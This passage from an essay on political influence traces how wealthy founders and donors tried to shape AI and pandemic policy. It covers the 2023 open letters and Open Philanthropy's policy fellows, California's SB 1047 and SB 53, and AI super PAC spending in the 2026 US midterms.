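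A donor's influence is hard to find here. Bankman-Fried was in prison by 2025. His family's foundation had paid for some reporting on the origins of COVID-19, which may have helped a little to keep the question open, but Republican politicians had many other reasons to pursue it. Open Philanthropy had funded Gronvall's centre at Johns Hopkins, and she opposed the result. Without Trump's order, the 2024 policy would have taken effect the next day, so the realistic alternative was closer review of the research without an outright funding ban.

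The order shows that Soares was too pessimistic about whether anything would happen, though less wrong about how. It came about because a different party took power and acted on its own view of the pandemic, much as Republican legislatures acted on theirs after mass shootings. Neither senior advisers nor a gradual improvement in government produced it. It also came more than five years after the pandemic began, which might be far too late for AI. Soares had been writing about worldwide coordination, while the order covers only one country's own spending and can be canceled by another president.

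### The WHO pandemic agreement

Governments did coordinate on pandemics more broadly. Charles Michel, then president of the European Council, proposed an international treaty in late 2020, and more than twenty national leaders endorsed the idea in March 2021. The member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) negotiated for over three years and adopted the agreement on 20 May 2025. The United States, which was withdrawing from the WHO under Trump, did not take part in the final talks.

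Under the WHO pandemic agreement, countries should improve surveillance, share technology and give poorer countries fairer access to vaccines. Negotiators left the hardest question, what a country gets in return for sharing samples of a new virus, to a later annex. Countries could not sign the agreement until they had settled the annex, and it needs sixty ratifications to take effect. The agreement gives the WHO no power to impose lockdowns or vaccine mandates.

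Donors had somewhat more to do with the WHO pandemic agreement than with Trump's order. The Gates Foundation is among the WHO's largest funders, and CEPI had spent years working on how to get vaccines to poor countries quickly. But governments proposed and negotiated the treaty. They had already rewritten the international health rules in 2005, after SARS, so they would probably have negotiated something after COVID-19 without Gates. The agreement does not ban gain-of-function research, and Wain-Hobson notes that Europe, Canada, Japan and Australia have not followed the American restrictions.

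## Founders and funders warn about AI, 2014–2023

Donors to pandemic preparedness could point to a disease that had killed hundreds of thousands of Americans, but the founders who warned about AI between 2014 and 2022 had no comparable example because the systems they feared did not exist yet. The founders' results in those years show roughly how much money, fame and access could achieve before any warning event.

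### The first warnings

The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that a machine far more intelligent than people might pursue goals its makers had not intended, and that nobody knew how to prevent this. Bill Gates and Elon Musk both recommended the book, as Brundage notes in *Taking superintelligence seriously* (2015). In 2014 Musk, who runs the car maker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, compared AI developers to people who summon demons and think they can control them.

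In January 2015 Musk gave the Future of Life Institute (FLI) $10 million for AI safety research. Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype, had co-founded the nonprofit. A centre led by Bostrom received $1.5 million of Musk's gift. Open Philanthropy, which Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna fund, added $1.2 million that August, according to Longterm Wiki's *Future of Life Institute*.

In a Reddit question-and-answer session in late January 2015, Bill Gates wrote that he didn't understand why some people were not concerned about AI. In two blog posts early that year, Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up incubator Y Combinator, called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence and asked governments to regulate it.

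Most of these people also had money in AI, or soon would. Tallinn had invested early in DeepMind, the London company that Google bought in 2014, and in 2021 he led Anthropic's first large funding round, of $124 million, which Moskovitz joined. Gates's fortune began with Microsoft, which later became the main investor in OpenAI, the company Altman runs. Someone who expects AI to be powerful has a reason both to fear it and to invest in it, so these financial interests don't make the warnings insincere. They do make it hard to tell whether these people ask for a particular rule out of fear or financial interest.

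### What they obtained without an event

In April 2026 Musk testified in a lawsuit against OpenAI that he had met President Barack Obama alone in 2015. He said he had asked no favours for his company and "spent an hour" on the dangers of AI, according to Kastle FM. *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, asked him whether anyone else had ever said the meeting was about AI safety. Savitt also asked about press reports or White House statements, according to Lopatto and Robertson (2026). Musk had told the story in a 2018 podcast interview, so he did not invent it for the trial, but nobody else seems to have confirmed it.

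On 12 October 2016 the White House published a report on the future of AI, after public workshops and a request for comments. It noted that "some influential industry leaders" had drawn attention to the fear that superintelligent machines could escape human control. The report concluded that such long-term concerns "should have little impact on current policy", a line MIRI quotes in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016). The officials reasoned that the right policies for the next few years were almost the same whether or not the fears were justified. In an interview that year, Obama said he had told his national security team not to worry much yet about machines taking over the world. He was more concerned about hostile people using AI to break into computer systems.

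So the officials did not simply ignore the founders. They had understood the argument and concluded that it gave them nothing to do yet.

Musk next turned to the states, speaking on 15 July 2017 to governors in Rhode Island, more than thirty of them according to Inverse. Futurism's *Elon Musk* quotes him saying that regulation normally comes after "a whole bunch of bad things happen" and the public protests. With AI, he said, this would be too late. He was in effect asking the governors to act without waiting for a warning event. He said the first step was for government to gain "insight" into the research, after which people would be "extremely afraid".

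Some of the governors doubted the wisdom of regulating a technology still in development, according to KPBS's *Elon Musk Warns Governors* (2017). Musk had begun by asking some of them to lift state laws that stopped Tesla from selling cars directly to customers, as SBS's *Elon Musk talks cars, and humanity's fate* recounts. Seeking less regulation of his own product probably weakened his case for regulating a technology that other people were building. No state set up an AI regulator in response.

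About a week later Mark Zuckerberg, the founder of Facebook, called people who spread doomsday scenarios about AI "pretty irresponsible". Musk replied that Zuckerberg's understanding of the subject was limited.

Musk also responded by founding OpenAI, a nonprofit, with Altman and others in December 2015, partly as a counterweight to Google. His lawyer told the jury that Musk had lobbied governments, but that "the government was not stepping up", according to *Elon Musk Testifies That He Started OpenAI to Prevent a ‘Terminator Outcome’* (2026). Musk gave OpenAI $38 million, the sum he names in The Decoder's *Elon Musk calls himself a fool for giving OpenAI $38 million*, and Open Philanthropy gave it another $30 million in 2017 for work on safety.

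Musk left OpenAI in 2018, and he and Altman disagree about why he had been involved. In court, Musk presented himself as the defender of OpenAI's safety mission. Altman testified that Musk had wanted a controlling stake or a merger with Tesla, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). Altman also recalled that when Musk's co-founders asked what would happen to that control if he died, Musk said maybe he should pass it to his children (Bloomberg Government, *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*). Both men had a lot of money at stake when they testified, and Musk by then had his own AI company, xAI. But on either account, some of the people most worried about AI had responded by funding another frontier developer.

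The donors' money helped create a field of research. Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, says it "jumpstarted" work on AI safety from 2015 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). It has an interest in saying so, but few other donors were spending comparable sums. The founders had very little effect on policy before 2023. They got attention, and perhaps an hour-long meeting with a president, but no government restricted the development of advanced AI because of their warnings.

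### ChatGPT and the two letters of 2023

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and a more capable model, GPT-4, on 14 March 2023. Together, the two releases served as the first warning event of the AI cases, although neither caused a disaster. Anyone could try ChatGPT, so voters, journalists and officials all saw at about the same time how far AI had come.

On 22 March FLI published an open letter. Its signers asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not. They also wanted new regulators, outside audits and legal liability for harm. Musk and Tallinn signed. Musk was setting up xAI that month, and a pause would have held OpenAI back while his new company caught up. But he had been giving similar warnings for nine years, so helping xAI probably wasn't his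 only motive.

No laboratory stopped, and no government imposed a moratorium. Altman complained that the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". Gates said that asking one group to pause would not solve the problem.

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit with a $5.2 million grant from Open Philanthropy, published the second letter, a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Gates, Moskovitz, Tallinn, the head of Google DeepMind and the leaders of Anthropic signed it. Musk did not, nor did anyone from Meta, Facebook's parent company.

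Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*, suggests that the letter's lack of detail was a large part of its appeal for people like Altman, because they could emphasise how powerful their technology was without agreeing to anything that would limit them. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, said instead that the letter was short because people might object to small details in a longer text. He hoped it would inspire others to think about policy.

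Both explanations can be true, and both count against the assumption that rich backers want roughly the same thing. Musk signed only the letter that asked for a pause, while Altman and Gates signed only the one that proposed no specific policy. All three agreed that the danger was serious, but they had not endorsed a common policy for a government to enact.

On 16 May, Altman told a Senate committee that a new agency should license AI systems above a certain level of capability and be able to withdraw their licences. He also wanted safety standards and independent audits. He told the senators that he had no equity in OpenAI, which made his proposals look more disinterested than they were. According to Tech Brew, he admitted in court in 2026 that he had an indirect stake through Y Combinator's investment.

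### What governments did in 2023

The White House acted first, with the weakest kind of policy action. On 21 July 2023 it secured voluntary commitments from seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta. They promised to have their own staff and outsiders test new models before release, to protect the models from theft, and to develop ways to mark AI-generated content. The testing promises applied only to models more powerful than those already on the market, so no company had to withdraw or retest a product. There was no penalty for breaking any of the commitments.

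On 13 September Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, held a closed forum on AI where Musk, Gates, Zuckerberg and Altman spoke to more than sixty senators. Few witnesses in the historical cases had access like this. Schumer asked whether government should have a role in regulating AI, and every guest raised a hand. But the question was general enough for Zuckerberg and Musk to agree on, and the guests left without a common proposal. In May 2024 Schumer and three colleagues published a roadmap whose most specific request was $32 billion a year for AI research and development outside defence. Congress did not pass a law on the safety of frontier models.

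That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, developed Altman's licensing idea into a legislative framework, but it never became law.

President Biden went further than Congress with an executive order on 30 October. A company that trained a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations had to tell the government about the training, its security measures and the results of its safety tests. No publicly known model had then used that much computation in training. The order did not require a licence or allow the government to stop a release. It also included many provisions the founders had not asked for, on discrimination, workers' rights and the government's own use of AI.

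Two days later Britain opened a summit at Bletchley Park. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Several companies agreed to let governments test their models before release, and Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute to run such tests. Musk attended, and the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, interviewed him on stage afterwards.

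The two institutes were the most lasting result of the year, although later governments changed their names and emphasis. Rich founders deserve some credit for them. Sunak had met Altman and the heads of DeepMind and Anthropic in May and announced the summit two weeks later. But he also wanted Britain to have a leading role in AI, so he would probably have held some sort of AI summit after ChatGPT even without the founders, though it might have dealt less with catastrophe and more with ordinary harms and investment.

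Much the same applies to Biden's order. His administration had published a "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights" in October 2022, before ChatGPT's release, so it was already working on civil-rights questions about AI. The order's reporting rule for very large models is the part most likely to have depended on people who worried about an AI catastrophe.

Opposition grew during the following year. IBM, Meta, the chip maker Nvidia, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch supported lobbying against strict safety rules, arguing that the rules would give China the lead in AI. Representative Ted Lieu had been "freaked out" by advanced models in 2023, but by spring 2024 he wanted to know exactly what harm a law would prevent. Jay Obernolte, who led the House task force on AI, called licensing "the wrong path". Opponents had found an argument that worked,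 and alarm about AI was fading, as Birkland's account of events and delay would predict.

Donald Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. It had lasted less than fifteen months.

### Open Philanthropy's money in Washington

Officials learn from public warnings that a problem exists, but somebody has to turn the warning into a bill. Few congressional offices in 2023 had staff who understood AI. Open Philanthropy had begun funding such staff before ChatGPT came out.

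It worked mainly through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit founded in 2022. Horizon trains people with technical knowledge and helps them find one- or two-year posts in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. A 1970 law lets nonprofits pay the salaries of people who work in government, so the host office gets an expert for free. A fellow earns $113,000 a year and a junior fellow $75,000, according to Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*.

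Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, published in October 2023, drew wide attention to the programme. The article found that Horizon fellows worked for Schumer's three closest Senate allies on AI legislation, although at least one of these fellows worked mainly on biosecurity. A fellow in Blumenthal's office had come straight from OpenAI. Others worked at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, and at least two attended Schumer's closed forum.

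Open Philanthropy made much larger grants to think tanks. The main sums were:

- Horizon: about $2.9 million in 2022 for the first fellows. Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, gave another $11.8 million in 2023, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.
- Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET): $55 million before its launch in 2019 and $42 million in 2021.
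- RAND, a large research organisation that advises the government: $5.5 million in April 2023 for work on AI risk and $10 million in May for biosecurity.

Coefficient Giving says it has helped Moskovitz and Tuna give away more than $4 billion across all its causes. An outsider's analysis on the forum LessWrong, cited by Longterm Wiki, estimated that about $336 million of this had gone to AI safety by 2024.

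Jason Matheny connects several of these organisations. He was CSET's first director, oversaw technology and national security policy in Biden's White House, and then became head of RAND. In October 2023 he told an internal meeting that RAND's analyses had "informed" new export controls and an executive action due the following week, according to the Washington Examiner. The timing fits Biden's AI order. This is better evidence of influence than there is for the donors' pandemic campaign, because Matheny linked RAND's work to an upcoming government measure. However, the head of a think tank has a reason to tell his staff that their work mattered, and "informed" could mean anything from supplying the text to confirming what officials already thought.

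The fellows' effect on policy is harder to see. Blumenthal's office would not say whether its fellow had worked on the licensing plan, and other offices said that senior staff supervised theirs. RAND's Jeff Alstott had sent a licensing proposal to about forty congressional staff by April 2023, so the idea was also reaching Congress by other routes. The fellows may have had the most effect on policies that already had support for other reasons, such as export controls limiting China's access to advanced chips, which appeal to people worried about China as well as those worried about AI. One fellow worked on export controls at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and another researched them at the Bureau of Industry and Security, the agency that administers them.

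Horizon kept operating after the change of government, and by autumn 2025 it had placed nine fellows with Republican members of Congress and six with Democrats. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican who had hosted a fellow, introduced a bill that August to give American buyers priority for the best chips. His office did not answer when the Washington Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped shape it. The Senate added the bill to its version of the annual defence act, but Congress left it out of the final text.

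Funding fellows and think tanks fits Kingdon's theory better than signing a petition or spending an hour with the president. The fellows and think tanks were in place before the policy window opened, so proposals were ready when senators wanted them, though the senators still needed enough votes to pass them.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture can happen without anyone lying, because a rule can protect the largest companies even if all its supporters were thinking only about safety.

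The critics quoted by Politico concentrated on licensing. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, argued that licensing would entrench a few companies because only they could cope with it. She also thought that talk of extinction was drawing attention away from harms AI was already causing, such as bias, misinformation and loss of privacy. The computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a co-author of Biden's AI blueprint, summed up the network's message as "You should be scared out of your mind, and only I can help you". He feared that Congress would deal with AI only once before losing interest, and that if it spent that time on distant risks, it would not get to present ones.

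The critics also pointed to the funders' ties to AI companies. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic. Luke Muehlhauser, who had asked in 2013 whether elites would handle AI well, by then ran Open Philanthropy's AI policy grants and sat on Anthropic's board. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, was married to Anthropic's president. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight called the fellowships a conflict of interest because fellows could write laws on matters where their backers had a stake.

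The funders answered most of this criticism. Moskovitz promised to put any return from Anthropic back into philanthropy, and Open Philanthropy said Muehlhauser had no financial interest in the company. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said the programme pursued no particular policy and did not screen applicants for their beliefs. The claim about screening is a little too strong, at least for the programme's early days. In an August 2022 document, Open Philanthropy said the fellowship would consider people who "share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks", although it added that fellows need not hold any particular worldview.

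Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, argued that rules for frontier models would impose costs on rich companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic and spare small start-ups, which build less dangerous systems. Venkatasubramanian thought that limits on who could work on risky AI would instead favour the leading companies.

The answer depends on the rule. Suppose compliance costs $20 million a year. OpenAI, with $13 billion from Microsoft, could easily pay that, while a start-up with $30 million could not. But if the rule applies only above a high threshold of computing power, the start-up owes nothing until it tries to build a frontier model, and by then it needs far more than $20 million for computers. Levine's argument is therefore fairly good for a reporting rule like Biden's. It is weaker for licensing, because an agency could refuse a licence to a newcomer that has the money, and established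 companies would be advising that agency on what counts as safe.

Promises to give away profits address the suspicion about motives, but not how a rule would affect competition. However, members of the supposed network disagreed even about licensing. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in June 2023 that he opposed it because it "looks like picking winners".

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, had made a broader version of the charge that same month in his essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He borrowed an economist's account of the American ban on alcohol. Baptists supported the ban because they believed drink was evil, and bootleggers welcomed it because they could sell illegal liquor. In AI, he wrote, the Baptists sincerely fear catastrophe, while the bootleggers are chief executives who would profit if regulation protected them from competition. He expected the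 bootleggers to get what they wanted. He thought anyone who took a salary or grants to spread alarm about AI was probably a bootlegger too.

The bootlegger analogy is useful, but it also applies to Andreessen. His firm invests in AI start-ups, and he sat on the board of Meta, which was giving its models away and stood to lose from strict licensing. If a financial interest discredits Altman's request for rules, it should also discredit Andreessen's opposition to them. The bootleggers had not got what they wanted from Washington by January 2025 either. Congress had not enacted licensing, and the voluntary commitments and Biden's reporting rule did not keep anyone out of the market.

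David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became Trump's adviser on AI, revived the charge in October 2025, when he accused Anthropic of using fear to pursue regulatory capture. In November he blamed public distrust of AI on a $1 billion "Doomer Industrial Complex", as Roytburg (2025) reports in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*. The figure came from the writer Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had traced much of the money behind hundreds of groups to a few donors, chiefly Moskovitz but also Tallinn, Sam Bankman-Fried and Vitalik Buterin, the creator of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. Sacks cited a poll in which 83% of Chinese respondents but only 39% of Americans thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms.

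An Open Philanthropy spokesperson replied that AI had enormous potential as well as unprecedented risks, and that leaders across the political spectrum shared this view. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, gave a stronger answer, that most people who worry about AI worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, not the dangers these donors have paid to publicise. Sacks was probably right that a few rich people had paid for much of the organised concern about extinction. But the gap between American and Chinese opinion is poor evidence that they also caused the wider distrust, because the two countries differ in many ways besides how much is spent on AI safety.

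## Rich backers on opposite sides: state AI laws and election money

Sacks complained about rich people funding warnings about AI, but rich people also fund the campaign against AI rules. Between 2024 and 2026 the two sides fought over bills in California and New York, over whether Congress should stop states from regulating AI, and over who would be elected to the next Congress.

### SB 1047

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, a bill that went further than anything the White House had done in 2023. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in Biden's executive order, at a cost of more than $100 million. A developer would have had to write and follow a safety plan, test whether its model could help cause a catastrophe, keep the ability to shut the model down, and hire an outside auditor. California's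 attorney general could have sued a company that broke the rules.

No AI disaster had prompted the bill, so its supporters had to argue from what later models might do. Musk wrote in August 2024 that it was a "tough call" but that California should probably pass the bill, which would have covered his company, xAI, as well as his rivals. Anthropic got several of the changes it asked for, then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. OpenAI opposed the bill, arguing that the federal government should make such rules. Fifteen months earlier, Altman had asked the Senate for something stricter than the bill. Google and Meta also opposed it. The founders had agreed in 2023 that the danger was serious, but they split over the first American bill that would have bound their companies.

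Many venture capitalists also fought the bill. Fortune describes Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, as a particularly forceful opponent. Casado later said that an investor should be only one voice in such a debate, but "in that case I was actually driving the conversation". He objected most to making developers liable, which he called a break with 30 to 40 years of policy on software. It was a break, but whether it was a bad one depends on whether advanced AI is as safe as other software, which the two sides disputed.

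Both chambers passed the bill, but Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He argued that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and so could give the public a false sense of security. Investors, by contrast, had objected that the bill was too strict. Newsom might have vetoed it even without their opposition, since Nancy Pelosi and other Democrats in Congress also opposed it, and California's budget depends heavily on the taxes that technology workers pay. Still, the bill's opponents had the easier task at the end, because they only had to persuade the governor.

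### Congress leaves the states alone

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed Trump's tax and spending bill with a clause that barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The clause relied on preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same matter, but it set no federal safety rules to replace them. Several large AI companies and investors wanted preemption to avoid following fifty sets of rules. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued publicly that a ten-year ban was too blunt.

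The Senate struck out the clause on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, had agreed to a shorter ban with the clause's main champion, Ted Cruz, but then changed her mind. Once the clause was certain to fail, even Cruz voted to remove it, so the margin exaggerates the opposition. Republican governors and child-safety groups had led much of the resistance for their own reasons, so donors worried about extinction can't claim much of the credit.

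Supporters of preemption tried again later that year, through the annual defence act, and failed again. NOTUS attributes the two failures to opposition from both parties. In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't override a state law by itself.

Meanwhile California had passed a narrower law, SB 53, also by Wiener, which Newsom signed exactly a year after his veto. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. It doesn't require outside audits or a means of shutting a model down, and the maximum fine is $1 million per violation. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act that December after negotiating it down to something close to SB 53. Her version removed the legislature's ban on releasing models that posed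 an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and cut the maximum fine for repeat violations from $30 million to $3 million.

The Los Angeles Times column *Elon abandons Trump, but AI marches on* says the industry watered down SB 53 and pressed Newsom not to back it until the companies consented. The columnist wants stricter rules, but the difference between the two California bills supports her account. She also describes a report Newsom released in November 2026, after a year of AI incidents that included the attack on Hugging Face. It recommends that outside agencies monitor safety standards, that companies prove they can switch their models off, and that the state be able to order an emergency shutdown. Two of these ideas resemble parts of the bill he vetoed in 2024. His change of view is some evidence that warning events matter, although he had only weeks left in office and was preparing a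 possible run for president.

### Leading the Future and Public First

The investors' side set up its election network, Leading the Future, in August 2025. This group of super PACs, backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had $100 million for AI-friendly politicians in both parties (Fortune, 2025). It wanted one national set of rules in place of state laws. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes Fairshake, a super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency industry, as the model. Fairshake had raised a huge sum, punished candidates who wanted strict rules and rewarded possible allies in either party.

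Weigel (2025), in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, noticed a problem with copying Fairshake. Only a small minority of Americans own cryptocurrency, so few voters cared how Congress regulated it, but a great many already worried about AI. Gold (2025), in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*, notes that Leading the Future's first advertisement for a candidate called a Texas Republican a "Trump conservative" and mentioned technology investment and China, but not AI.

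In response, two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First late in 2025 to support candidates who wanted to regulate AI. Its nonprofit arm, Public First Action, had raised $80 million by the summer of 2026, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Amodei himself gave the network another $1 million. Sledge reports that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the company's money on elections. This condition probably matters less than it seems to, because Anthropic's money can pay for the group's other work, leaving more of the other donors' money for campaigns.

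Meta started its own super PAC to resist state rules, and a PAC it backed spent more than $1.2 million on state-level primaries in Texas, according to The Texas Tribune (2026).

Leading the Future's fundraising claims are hard to reconcile with its filings. It said it had raised $125 million in 2025, but Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry's $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) found only $50.8 million in the federal reports of the super PAC and its affiliates, including $12.5 million each from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. The larger figure may include promised gifts and money for a nonprofit arm that does not report its donors in the same way. A group that wants to frighten legislators also has a reason to announce the largest total it can defend. By April the network put its total at more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape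 as cash piles up* (2026).

### The Bores primary

In November 2025 Leading the Future chose its first target, Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who had sponsored the RAISE Act. He was running in the Democratic primary for the Manhattan House seat Jerry Nadler was giving up. The primary winner was almost sure to win the seat, so this was a good race in which to defeat one politician as a warning to others.

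Bores was far from the front-runner when the attack began, and Weigel thought the attention helped him because he could now tell voters that the AI industry was afraid of him. It also brought him money, because groups linked to Anthropic backed him, according to WNYC's *New York primary could forecast future for Democrats*.

Leading the Future spent about $8.1 million against him. The totals on his side vary with who did the counting:

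- NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* put Public First's spending at roughly $13 million.
- Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, gives about $15 million for the same network.
- City & State (2026) cites a tally by Politico of around $18 million, which adds a super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen.

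Sledge found in federal records that the two networks together spent $21.3 million on Bores, including $8.1 million against him. That leaves about $13 million, so the lowest figure is probably closest to what Public First reported as direct spending.

On any of these counts, Bores had well over half the AI money, but he lost. Micah Lasher led him by 39% to 35% with 85% of the vote counted on 23 June, according to the Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* (2026). The better-funded side had also lost in the Colorado recalls. Lasher also had advantages unrelated to AI. He had once worked for Nadler, who supported him as his successor.

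Leading the Future could say that it had beaten Bores, who wrote a state AI law. But Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so the seat did not go to an opponent of regulation. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) also doubted that the result was a simple win for AI money or would scare other candidates away from the subject. Without the attack, Bores would have faced fewer hostile ads, but he would probably also have been less well known and had far less support. The margin of a few points is too small to show which effect was larger.

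Leading the Future then lost some of its donors because of the race. Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million after OpenAI's employees protested, and the investor Ron Conway, its only named Democratic funder, said in October that he would not give again, according to NDTV Profit. Altman said the same month that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Brockman still had his fortune, but he also had to run a company whose employees could object to how he used his money.

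In Politico's *Silicon Valley’s anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor*, Nathan Calvin of the AI safety group Encode said politicians no longer seemed particularly afraid of Leading the Future. Calvin had campaigned for SB 53, so he wanted this to be true, but the lost donors make his claim believable.

### The November results

Democrats won the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, taking at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

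Both AI networks claimed success. NDTV Profit reports that 41 of the 48 congressional candidates backed by Leading the Future won, or 85%, with two races still uncalled. Ten of the 17 backed by Public First won, or 59%. They included Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who wrote Colorado's AI law.

A win rate is a poor measure of influence, because a group can raise it by backing people who were going to win anyway. A better measure is how many more candidates won than would have won without the group's money. If a group backs 40 candidates who each have a 97% chance of winning and eight who each have a 40% chance, it should expect (40 × 0.97) + (8 × 0.40) = 42 winners even if its advertisements persuade nobody. These probabilities are invented, but they show how a group could report 41 wins out of 48 without changing any result.

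Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats, according to Stan. Shortly before election day, Sledge calculated that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. In the close races that Stan describes, most Republicans backed by either network lost.

The largest of these bets was in South Carolina, a state Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. Leading the Future's Republican arm and a closely linked super PAC spent $4.8 million on the Republican senator Darline Graham. Some reports put the total at about $2 million because they count only the Republican arm's spending. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". The money arrived in the final weeks, when Graham was already in trouble, so it probably didn't cause her defeat.

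Money can matter more in a safe district's primary than in November, because the primary decides who goes to Congress. Leading the Future spent $27.38 million on primaries because it thought money did more at that stage to make candidates known and to shape their approach to AI policy, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. But it often backed favourites. Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC* describes two of its Senate candidates, in Louisiana and Oklahoma, as front-runners whom Trump had already endorsed. The network's $1.1 million is more likely to have made a difference in Melissa Bean's primary win in Illinois, although cryptocurrency and pro-Israel groups were also helping her. Public First's money may have mattered most for Valerie Foushee of North Carolina, who narrowly survived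 a primary in March with more than $1.6 million of its support.

Backing candidates who are likely to win anyway can still make sense for a donor who mainly wants their gratitude, but gratitude doesn't reliably bring support on policy. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the Republican who won the governorship of Florida, but he then supported state AI rules that its funders opposed. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of its main beneficiaries in the House, called for federal guardrails.

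### Why the spending totals differ

Published totals for AI election money range from $43.3 million, in WYSU (2026), to well over $100 million, mostly because they count different periods, groups and kinds of spending.

| Source | Period | What the total covers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fortune (2026), citing the publication Transformer | To late June | AI-related super PACs, 2026 elections | More than $50 million |
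| WYSU, citing OpenSecrets | To mid-July | AI-focused super PACs, congressional races only | $43.3 million |
| Sledge | The primaries | The two networks | $50.7 million |
| Stan, citing Tech Influence Watch | Whole cycle | AI super PACs, 68 House and Senate seats | $79 million |
| NDTV Profit | Whole cycle | Public First's own figure, plus a minimum for Leading the Future | At least $117 million |

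The last total is the sum of $63 million for Public First and $54 million for Leading the Future. It probably includes spending that a count of House and Senate advertising leaves out, such as the money for Donalds, transfers to other committees and perhaps the groups' running costs. The $79 million is the better measure of what voters in congressional races saw, but the larger total is a better guide to what the donors were willing to spend.

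Neither network spent all its money. Leading the Future held $31 million in July, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026), and finished with just over $20 million. Observers told Sledge that the groups limited their spending because the public had turned against AI. Leading the Future's belief that primaries were better value could also partly explain why it had money left.

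### Musk's $445 million and the exit polls

Musk spent several times as much as both networks together. The Straits Times' *Elon Musk feels ‘foolish’ for spending big on Republicans* puts his gifts at more than $445 million, including about $229 million for Ken Paxton, the Republican Senate candidate in Texas. The Los Angeles Times' *Elon Musk backs away from Trump’s MAGA brand* (2026) gives lower figures of over $400 million in total and about $200 million for Paxton, but it counts only Trump-aligned Republicans running in November. Paxton lost, and Democrats also won the Texas governorship.

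On 18 November Musk said he felt "pretty foolish" for spending so much and "not seeing much for it", though he acknowledged that the result might have been worse without his money. He had wanted to keep a Republican majority in the Senate so that neither party would control the presidency and both chambers in 2029, according to CBS News' *Elon Musk says he's "not MAGA," feels "foolish"*. AI safety was not his stated purpose. Musk had backed SB 1047 in 2024, but he was now the largest donor to a party whose president wanted to stop states from passing such laws.

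Other donors also gave mostly outside the AI networks. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, count $116 million from Andreessen and Horowitz, mainly to Republicans. Leading the Future received $50 million of that. They also count $50 million from Brockman and his wife. Half of this may be the $25 million that Brockman gave to Trump's super PAC, according to Bloomberg Government's *Schwarzman, OpenAI’s Brockman Boost $102 Million Trump War Chest* (2026).

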